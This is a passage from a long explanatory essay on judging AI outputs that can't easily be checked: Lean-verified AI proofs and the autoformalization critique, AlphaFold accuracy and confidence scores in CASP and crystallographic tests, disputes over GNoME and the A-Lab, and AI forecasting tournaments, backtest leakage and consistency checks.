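Even a faithful formal statement may cover only part of what a paper announces. OpenAI's six papers of December 4, 2026 concern the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says roughly that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard one. A single exception disproves it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes the machine-checked proof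 that the conjecture is false from the claim of infinitely many exceptions, which still depends on the written arguments.

### The case that Lean checks the wrong thing

The broadest criticism of this kind of verification appeared on the day of the October release. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. They argue that a successful Lean check may give no confidence in the written proof that people read.

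Autoformalization can refer to two different jobs. In the easier one, the theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, and an AI system has to produce some Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the harder one, the system has to translate the whole text so that every definition and step in Lean keeps the author's meaning. A system doing the easier job can replace a faulty argument with a valid one without flagging the change, in which case Lean accepts the new proof even though the written one is still wrong.

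Bastounis and colleagues then prove that the harder job has no general solution. They show that correctly resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which readers do from context, is harder than the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop. The task lies above every level of a standard scale for ranking unsolvable problems. Bastounis and colleagues also give examples of actual mistranslations and conclude that the Lean proof of Navier–Stokes blowup doesn't correspond to the written one. Reed (2026) reported for the news site El-Balad that one of Hansen's examples is in Lemma 8.6, where *m* + 4 became *m* + 5.

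This argument doesn't show that the theorem might be false. By their own account of the easier job, the theorem has a proof if the statement is right and Lean accepts a proof of it without "sorry" or extra axioms. If the written Lemma 8.6 contains a slip, the Lean version has repaired it, and the paper needs a correction. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also sees the danger in the coding rather than in bugs in Lean, since Lean might verify a different theorem from the one people had in mind. Gasarch thinks Lean has a good track record but is now in uncharted territory, and expects people to read, understand and where necessary fix the proofs, which will take time.

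The impossibility result is also about the worst case. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but programmers still know that most of their own programs will. Similarly, three number theorists can agree that nine lines of Lean express the intended mathematics, even though no general method can translate all mathematical prose.

The objection matters for anyone who uses the paper and not the theorem. Suppose a mathematician builds on Lemma 8.6 from the written version because "the proof is checked in Lean." Lean checked a neighboring lemma, and nobody has checked this one. An engineer who copies an estimate from page 80 runs the same risk. The safe practice is to cite the formal statement of whatever one uses, but most mathematicians can't read Lean.

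### Is it enough to know that it's true?

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version is roughly 17 million lines long. A person reading it forty hours a week, at ten seconds per line, would need almost 23 years to finish.

Misstating the hypothesis is less of a worry here than usual, because people had written a short formal version of it into Mathlib years earlier, when there was no proof to fit it to. The case therefore isolates a question that philosophers had mostly discussed with smaller examples. If the process is reliable and the theorem is true, but nobody can follow why it is true, do mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis holds?

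De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that something essential is missing, because a proof should be something one mathematician can understand and pass on to another. Such a proof gives a person reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. They admit that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians constantly trust colleagues about areas they don't know, but they hold that a mathematician can in principle always check a proof instead of trusting someone else.

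Benjamin Friedman takes a similar view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and won't claim to know them without having studied the proof. Part of the reason is that doubting a claim can improve a person's understanding. In an example Friedman takes from the mathematician David Bessis, a person tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, fails, and becomes convinced that it can't be done. The attempt also gives the person a better picture of lines and circles. Being told that Lean had verified the claim would produce the same belief without improving that picture.

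The debate over computer proofs is older than the proof assistant Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ, using a computer to go through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had changed what mathematicians mean by proof. Until then, he held, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning take it in and check it from start to finish, but nobody had surveyed this one. In his view, its key lemma rested on what amounted to a computer experiment, so people knew the theorem in the way they know a result in physics.

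Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon, who at first gives proofs that the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on the computer has the same form. It is better than relying on Simon because people have good evidence that computers work, but that evidence comes from physics and engineering. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that being able to survey a proof matters to how people check it, not to whether it is a proof, so new ways of checking don't require a new concept of proof.

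Someone who accepts reliable processes can agree with nearly all of Tymoczko's description without being troubled by it. Lean does well by the standards of Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism. People can rerun its proofs on a second kernel, and experts stand behind it. Even the soundness bug does little harm to its record, since people found it and published an account of it. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis is about as well supported as anything in mathematics, and better supported than many theorems whose proofs only a few specialists have read.

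*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) approaches the question through the history of computing. David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The definition does not require anyone to understand the proof. Mathematicians adopted it and boasted of its objectivity, but hardly any wrote proofs that way, and Nesterov calls the boast a convenient lie. Programmers faced a similar choice and adopted the formal standard. They count a neural network that beats a grandmaster as a chess program, although nobody can say what chess knowledge it contains.

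It seems a little unfair to call relying on Lean an appeal to authority. Anyone can rerun a Lean file on a different kernel without trusting the company that made it, and all 17 million lines are open to inspection. This is close to what De Toffoli and Duede ask for when they say that a person can in principle go back and check. But the file doesn't contain an idea that anyone can hold in their head, and on this point their complaint seems right.

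How much that matters depends on the use. The October result on the zeta function also covers related functions, and it turns some algorithms that rely on chance, such as a common test for whether a number is prime, into ones that always give the right answer. The gain is theoretical, because the chance-based versions are already fast. An engineer who uses such a test needs the theorem to be true and correctly stated, and checking the proof in Lean and reading the statement carefully can establish both. A mathematician who wants to push the strip further also needs to understand why the method stops where it does, which means working through 199 pages.

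## Predicted protein structures and materials awaiting experiment

A biologist who uses a predicted protein structure, like an engineer who uses a theorem, mainly needs it to be right. Whether anyone can explain why the protein takes that shape matters less. An experiment, rather than a proof checker, can settle whether the structure is right, and biologists have compared so many predictions with experiments that they know fairly well how often and where the predictions go wrong. Predicted protein structures are probably the strongest case for acting on AI answers before verifying them.

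A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred of them, that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs bind to it. Reading the amino acid sequence from a gene is cheap, but finding the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence, and about 200 million of its predictions are publicly available. Callaway and Naddaf reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (2026) that a newer collection, made with a program called ESMFold2, adds far more. Experimenters have solved only a few hundred thousand structures, so most of these predictions will never be confirmed by experiment.

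### A contest with sealed answers

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. Experimenters who are about to solve a protein's structure give the organizers its sequence and keep the result secret. Research groups then submit predictions, typically within three weeks, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Once the experimental structures are available, independent assessors compare them with the predictions. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge.

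For a single protein, the assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one. They calculate the percentage of predicted residues (individual amino acids) that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, then average the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a meter, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 raised the median of the best scores above 90 out of 100, which for many proteins is about as close to the experimental structure as experimental uncertainty allows. One contest is a small sample, so DeepMind's *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* also tested the program on a large set of experimental structures deposited after its training data ended, and found similar accuracy.

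Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, give the results of the 2024 round, in which 110 groups filed more than 128,000 models:

| What the groups had to predict | How well they did |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Most predictions about as close to experiment as possible |
| Complexes of several proteins | Typical score of about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between proteins |
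| Small molecules bound to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions accurate enough for a chemist to use |
| RNA | Almost all poor unless a similar structure was already known |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Ten targets, five partial successes, one accurate prediction of a new shape |

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, 2025) found no single-protein target whose overall fold the participating groups had got wrong. Complexes were harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right.

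Much the same technology produced all these results, so a laboratory can't assume that AlphaFold is as reliable for RNA as it is for single proteins. Researchers have some idea why it fails. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species, and positions that tend to change together probably touch. An antibody and its target haven't evolved together in this way, so predictions of antibody complexes are among the worst failures. For RNA, the most likely explanation is that AlphaFold has far fewer known structures to train on.

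The scores for single proteins slightly overstate the field's accuracy because they use the best model that any group submitted for each target, and a laboratory can't know in advance which group that will be. AlphaFold 3 on its own had a similar median score to the best single method, but produced more poor models.

Groups submitted their predictions for the 2026 round over the summer and met in Rome at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, including in single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and chooses among their outputs. A first place shows that a team did better than the others, but not how closely its models matched experiment.

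The call for targets in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* discourages experimenters from submitting proteins that AlphaFold 3 can already model well: "If it struggles, we want it." An overseer who calculates an error rate from even the full 2026 scores will therefore overestimate it, at least for ordinary proteins.

### A confidence score for every residue

AlphaFold also gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). According to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, the score estimates how well the local structure would agree with an experiment. The test compares the predicted distances from a residue to its neighbors within 15 Å with the real distances, and counts how many match to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. A score of 90 is a prediction that about 90% of those comparisons will match, not a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place.

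Users usually read the score in bands:

- **Above 90:** very high confidence.
- **70 to 90:** confident.
- **50 to 70:** low confidence.
- **Below 50:** very low confidence, often because that part of the protein has no fixed shape.

The public AlphaFold database colors residues by confidence band, with light blue for scores from 70 to 90 and yellow for scores from 50 to 70. UCSF's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* discourages this scheme because it makes a residue that scores 71 look much safer than one that scores 69.

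DeepMind tested the confidence scores in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* on 10,215 recently solved protein chains from outside the training data and found them well calibrated. The scores were about as likely to be too high as too low, and their correlation with real accuracy was 0.76. They are therefore reliable across a large set of residues, but the score for any single residue can still be quite wrong.

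The score also measures only local confidence. If a flexible link joins two rigid parts of a protein, both parts can score above 90 even when the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate of how reliably it has placed the parts relative to each other, and judging the overall shape requires both measures.

AlphaFold 2's own scores are better than independent methods at identifying its most accurate predictions. In the 2024 contest, organizers gave the groups about 8,000 models of each protein and asked them to pick out the most accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, choosing by AlphaFold 2's scores typically gave a model 0.02 worse than the best available, while the best independent methods gave one about 0.05 worse. This is probably because DeepMind fitted the score to measured structures, so training did not reward high scores for bad predictions.

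Confidence estimates are less developed for interfaces, the places where two proteins meet. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) corrects AlphaFold's interface scores after the fact, much as Brier suggested that rain forecasters adjust their scale, by fitting a curve that turns each score into the probability that the predicted interface reaches a set standard of quality. General-purpose AI agents seem to have nothing comparable yet. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), coding agents predicted structures themselves. They did reasonably well with access to databases of known proteins, but were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

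### Comparing predictions with crystals

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, ran the most useful check for someone deciding whether to rely on a predicted protein structure. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein, computes a map of where its electrons are, and builds a model from the map. Other researchers usually compare a prediction with that model. Some had argued that when the two disagree, the prediction might be the better one, because parts of such maps are blurry.

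To test this, Terwilliger and colleagues recomputed the maps from the X-ray data without using the crystallographers' models. They started with all 215 suitable structures that crystallographers had solved by a method common for difficult proteins in a six-month period, and kept the 102 with the clearest results. AlphaFold's predictions helped to produce the maps, which if anything should have favored AlphaFold. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the crystallographers' models, so the crystallographers were generally right where the two differed.

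The table gives the errors in the position of each residue's central carbon atom. The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, to indicate how much the shape varies even between experimental structures.

| pLDDT | Typical (median) error | Share wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
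| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score clearly works, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But even at very high confidence (scores above 90), one residue in ten was badly misplaced, twice the rate of such differences between two crystal structures of the same protein. Because 86% of the residues in the sample scored above 90, that band contained about two thirds of all the large errors. Someone who checked only the low-confidence regions would have missed most of them.

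Side chains were predicted less reliably than the backbone. Each residue has a side chain, a small group of atoms that sticks out from the main chain and carries out much of the protein's chemistry. Among residues that scored 70 or more, 20% of side chains pointed a different way from those in the crystallographer's model, and the X-ray data clearly ruled out 7%. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked the 733 residues that the original publications had discussed by name, mostly because they mattered to the protein's function. The data ruled out 7% of those side chains too, so the predictions were no more reliable for these residues than for the rest.

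This sample was easier for AlphaFold than many uses would be. In human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90, and 42% score below 70. If each score band had the same error rate as in the table, a little over 40% of human residues would be off by more than 2 Å, compared with about 13% in the sample. That estimate is probably too high, because many low-scoring human regions have no single correct position.

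### Where the predictions fail

Those floppy regions are called intrinsically disordered. AlphaFold 2 tends to draw them as long loose loops with low scores, which fairly reflects the lack of a definite structure to predict. Newer programs can be less helpful. AlphaFold 3 is a generative model that starts from randomly placed atoms and refines them step by step into a structure, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Abramson and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that this sometimes produced neat, compact structure where a real protein has none. They reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's loose loops to the training data. The invented parts usually still get low scores, but a person looking only at the picture would no longer see the warning.

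Many proteins switch between two or more shapes. AlphaFold normally returns one of them, and its score doesn't show whether that is the one a researcher needs. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the state of the art here as very poor. Predictions are also hard to score, because a model that matches no known structure may be a real shape that nobody has observed. Terwilliger and colleagues found a possible example, in which a confident prediction did not match the experimental map at a spot where the map suggested that the protein chain took several positions.

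AlphaFold can also miss the effects of mutations. Replacing a single amino acid can disrupt a protein's structure, and many inherited diseases begin this way. In *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, Buel and Walters (2022) tested mutations that experiments had shown to be disruptive, and AlphaFold still predicted the normal fold. A likely reason is that AlphaFold relies on patterns across hundreds of related sequences, which one changed amino acid barely alters, and those related proteins all fold properly. An intact predicted structure is therefore not good evidence that a patient's mutation is harmless.

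Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) took this kind of test further in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. They used an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. First they replaced the residues lining the pocket with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so little remained to hold the ATP in place. Then they replaced the same residues with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. Four leading models, including AlphaFold 3, mostly still placed ATP in its usual position, in some cases with atoms overlapping. The models seem to have learned where ATP usually binds in proteins like this one, but much less about the physical interactions that hold it there.

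Remembering similar cases may be good enough for placing a familiar molecule in a familiar protein. But drug designers want new molecules, for which there may be no similar case, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a benchmark in which this type of method did much worse on novel combinations. Contestants also did badly at predicting how tightly molecules bind, even when given the correct structures. Newer systems have improved on some of this. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a benchmark meant to test unfamiliar cases.

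### Choosing and speeding up experiments

Laboratories mostly treat a predicted structure as a hypothesis, as Terwilliger and colleagues recommend. A biologist might see that two residues touch in the predicted structure, guess that the contact holds the protein together, and change one of them to test the guess. If the prediction was wrong, the laboratory has lost a few weeks on an experiment that might have failed anyway. Without the prediction, it would have had less information for choosing an experiment.

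The tolerable error depends on the purpose. A researcher tracing the evolution of distantly related proteins, whose shapes may differ by 2 or 3 Å, can accept a typical error of 1.1 Å. The same error could ruin an attempt to work out how a drug fits into its target.

Predictions also help researchers carry out the experiments that check them. An X-ray detector records the strength of each diffracted ray but not its phase (roughly, the timing of the wave), which is needed to compute a map of the protein. Crystallographers often recover the phases by starting from a model that is already close to the correct structure. That model used to have to come from an experimental structure of a related protein. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where every such model had failed but an AlphaFold prediction worked, and *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* reports that predictions have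 extended the technique to proteins with no known relatives. A tool described in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* automatically alternates between rebuilding the model to fit the X-ray data and using the result to make a new prediction.

To avoid simply recovering their initial guess, crystallographers who start from a predicted structure set aside a small part of the X-ray data, never fit the model to it, and use it at the end to check how well the model matches. A bad starting model generally leads to a poor match. Predictions also occasionally help correct experimental structures. For three targets in the 2024 contest, they helped an assessor suggest improvements.

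### New materials and how to count them

Something similar seemed possible for materials after *Nature* published two papers in November 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presented GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals and predicts whether they are stable. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million candidates that looked stable when compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 still looked stable when the candidates were also compared with one another.

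DeepMind checked the energies with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. This is a serious test, but it doesn't establish that anyone can make the compound. According to the paper, other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a success rate, because those scientists were not working through a random sample of GNoME's list and nobody had counted the failed attempts.

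In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed DeepMind's predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many looked like minor variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" when it had no demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that others had made. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since a compound can be stable without being useful.

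The other paper, by Szymanski and colleagues, described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tries to make predicted compounds. The robots mix powders, heat them and take an X-ray pattern of the product, which software interprets. The paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days. This seemed to be the experimental check that GNoME's list lacked.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) reexamined the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. Their main objection is that the predictions gave each element its own set of positions in the crystal, while real crystals are often disordered, with similar elements sharing positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can give nearly the same X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the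 reported successes were probably known, disordered versions. They also found that the automatic interpretation of the patterns was often poor.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better. That is a reasonable defense of the robots, which made many compounds without help, but it gives little support to the claim that the compounds were new. An overseer who took "41 of 58" to mean that GNoME-style predictions had passed an experimental test would have been relying on an unreliable check.

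Protein scientists had advantages over the A-Lab's developers that had little to do with how good the AI was. By 2020 they had spent 25 years agreeing on what counts as a correct structure, and the people who predicted structures did not measure them. Their assessments included every target, even those everyone got wrong. AlphaFold also gave a confidence score for each part of a structure, so researchers could learn which parts to trust. The A-Lab's developers had to use new software to judge whether their own results were novel, and chemists disagree about what counts as novel.

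Since 1999 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests, similar to CASP, in which groups predict how organic molecules will pack together in a crystal. Those tests start with compounds that somebody has already made. A blind test for systems like GNoME would instead have to draw compounds at random from the list of predictions, and a laboratory would have to try to make them and report every failure. Even then a failure would be hard to interpret, because the compound might exist but the chemists might not have found the right way to make it.

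## AI forecasts of events and weather

A forecast is a blind test because nobody knows the outcome when it is made. Until the outcome is known, the overseer has to rely on the record of earlier forecasts. The reliability of that record depends on how good the questions were and how carefully people kept the answers from the AI.

### How the tournaments work

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions in a benchmark called ForecastBench. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, software generates half of the questions from public data. One from September 2025 was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later. The other half, such as whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026, come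 from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

The human benchmark is a group of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered a set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's score. Suppose the market price implies a 70% chance of an event, a forecaster predicts 80%, and the event happens. The forecaster's score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.05, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

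Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI and people on the same questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, it put 297 questions to 173 bots, AI systems that forecast without human help. Ten professional forecasters, the "Pros," answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Some questions asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter.

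Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another, usually by taking the median forecast. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the bot team's probability for the actual outcome by the Pro team's, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. If the bot team gave 60% to an outcome that happened and the Pro team gave it 70%, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15.

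### Standings in late 2026

The latest results appeared on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The table adds intervals for the 2024 and 2025 tournaments from *AI forecasting in 2026*, an earlier Metaculus analysis. The last interval is a rough estimate based on Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
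| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Within a year, the bots went from clearly worse than the Pros to about level with them. The Pros may still be slightly better, or slightly worse, but a hundred or so questions are too few to tell. The result also comes from a team of bots. Last summer, four of the ten Pros each beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12. An overseer who consults one bot, or averages every bot available, should expect to do worse than the table suggests.

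Results on ForecastBench have moved the same way. In October 2025 the best AI model had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. By early 2026 the superforecasters' lead had narrowed to 0.017, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from Cassi AI, searches the news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

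Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The published August scores were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters (Brier scores of about 0.055 and 0.060), on an index from 0 to 100 where always answering 50% scores 50. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that Cassi beat the market price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). The two intervals largely overlap.

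Changes in the index over time are easy to misread. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, and newer questions had raised that average.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute itself lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The Metaculus result supports much the same conclusion and doesn't have this problem, since its Pros answer new questions every season.

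### Beating the crowd

AI systems match top forecasters more easily than they match a market. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison is a little harsh, because ForecastBench gives forecasters a price that is ten days older and somewhat less accurate. But the institute's own baseline models did worse than even the older price. When given that price, they typically scored 68.1 on the index, while repeating it would have scored 70.9. Without it, they scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%.

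Those baseline models had no search tools, so they are a poor guide to a system like Cassi's, but they show that a good score can depend heavily on the crowd's forecasts. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, the top model in 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, described by Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market, and its explanations mentioned relying heavily on market trackers.

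Metaculus combines the predictions of everyone on the site into a crowd forecast. Off-the-shelf models were approaching the accuracy of this forecast by May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Specialized bots do better, and on August 20 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that was still running, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that make such bots, compares these standings to exhibition results.

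AI forecasts are most valuable on questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt, because when an active market exists, an overseer can look up the price. A track record from forecasts made with access to market prices probably overstates how well the system will do on questions without them.

### When the answers leak

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so developers often test a system on past events instead. They give it only the information available on an earlier date and ask it to predict what happened next. This is called backtesting, and flaws in the test can make a system look much better than it is.

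A backtest asks a model to forecast events whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the choice of questions can leak the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a model to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could only know the answer by 2025 if it were no. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer this without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, leaked information in this way.

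Search is a bigger problem because it can reveal what happened later. Web pages change while keeping their original dates, so a preview of a football match can become a report of the result and still pass a date filter. The ranking of old pages also reflects later events, even when the pages themselves contain no later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

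In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches reveal the outcomes of past questions. Starting in September 2026, they took 150 open questions from prediction markets and, every two days, recorded the results from four commercial search services. After the questions had settled, they ran the same searches again with date filters on. The new results all but revealed the outcome for as many as 92% of the questions. A backtest that relies on such filters therefore largely tests whether an AI can find the outcome in its search results, rather than whether it can predict it.

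They also used the recorded pages to test several models on exactly the evidence available at the time, and all the models were less accurate than the market. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. A model's track record with one search service may therefore not hold after the developer switches to another.

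A model's training data can also include the events it is asked to forecast. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model as a guide for users, but the training data may include later events. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. It is safer to test a model only on events after its release.

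Live tournaments avoid these leaks, but a forecaster who gambles can still win one, even though the Brier score rewards honesty on average. Suppose forty questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. A forecaster who honestly answers 50% to each one gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers 0% or 100% accordingly, which gives a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible 1 the other half. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad, but if many forecasters gamble, one of them will probably finish first.

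### Errors that show before the outcome

Some mistakes are visible immediately. Suppose a system puts the chance of event A at 60%, event B at 50%, and at least one of them happening at 40%. These numbers can't all be right. Whenever A happens, at least one event has happened, so the last number must be at least as high as the 60% given for A.

A system that gives A a probability of 60% and "A or B" a probability of 40% can be made to lose money. Suppose the system will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the probability it gives that event. A trader sells the system a ticket on A for 60 cents, buys a ticket on "A or B" for 40 cents, and is 20 cents ahead. If A happens, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out. If only B happens, the trader collects another dollar. If neither happens, neither ticket pays. The trader makes at least 20 cents in every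 case, without knowing anything about A or B.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this idea to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. In its version the price moves as the trader buys, which limits the profit, and a set of forecasts fails the check if the trader can guarantee at least 1 cent. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities *a* and *b*, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

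−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

This measure is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. Probabilities of 60% and 50% give just over 1 cent, so they barely fail. Probabilities of 95% and 1% give 1.6 cents, although they are only 4 points short of 100%. The measure is stricter near certainty, which suits an overseer who worries about rare disasters, for whom the difference between 1% and 5% can matter more than that between 50% and 60%.

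These checks work on forecasts about 2100 as well as on forecasts about next week. They also work on conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a government raises a tax. Overseers often care most about questions like this, but nobody ever observes what would have happened without the tax. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A simple check is whether the chance an AI gives to a tax rise followed by a recession equals the chance it gives to the tax rise times the chance it gives to a recession given the tax rise.

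Passing such checks shows very little by itself. A system will pass the check on opposites if it gives every event and its opposite 50%, or if it gives a 90% chance of snow in the Sahara tomorrow and a 10% chance of no snow. In the paper, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, probably because careful reasoning helps with both. That link would weaken if developers started training systems to pass the checks. A program could take a system's forecast for rain and subtract it from 100% to get the chance of no rain, which would make the two forecasts consistent without making the rain forecast more accurate. Failing a check is more informative because at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, though the check can't identify which.

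### Weather forecasts and daily scores

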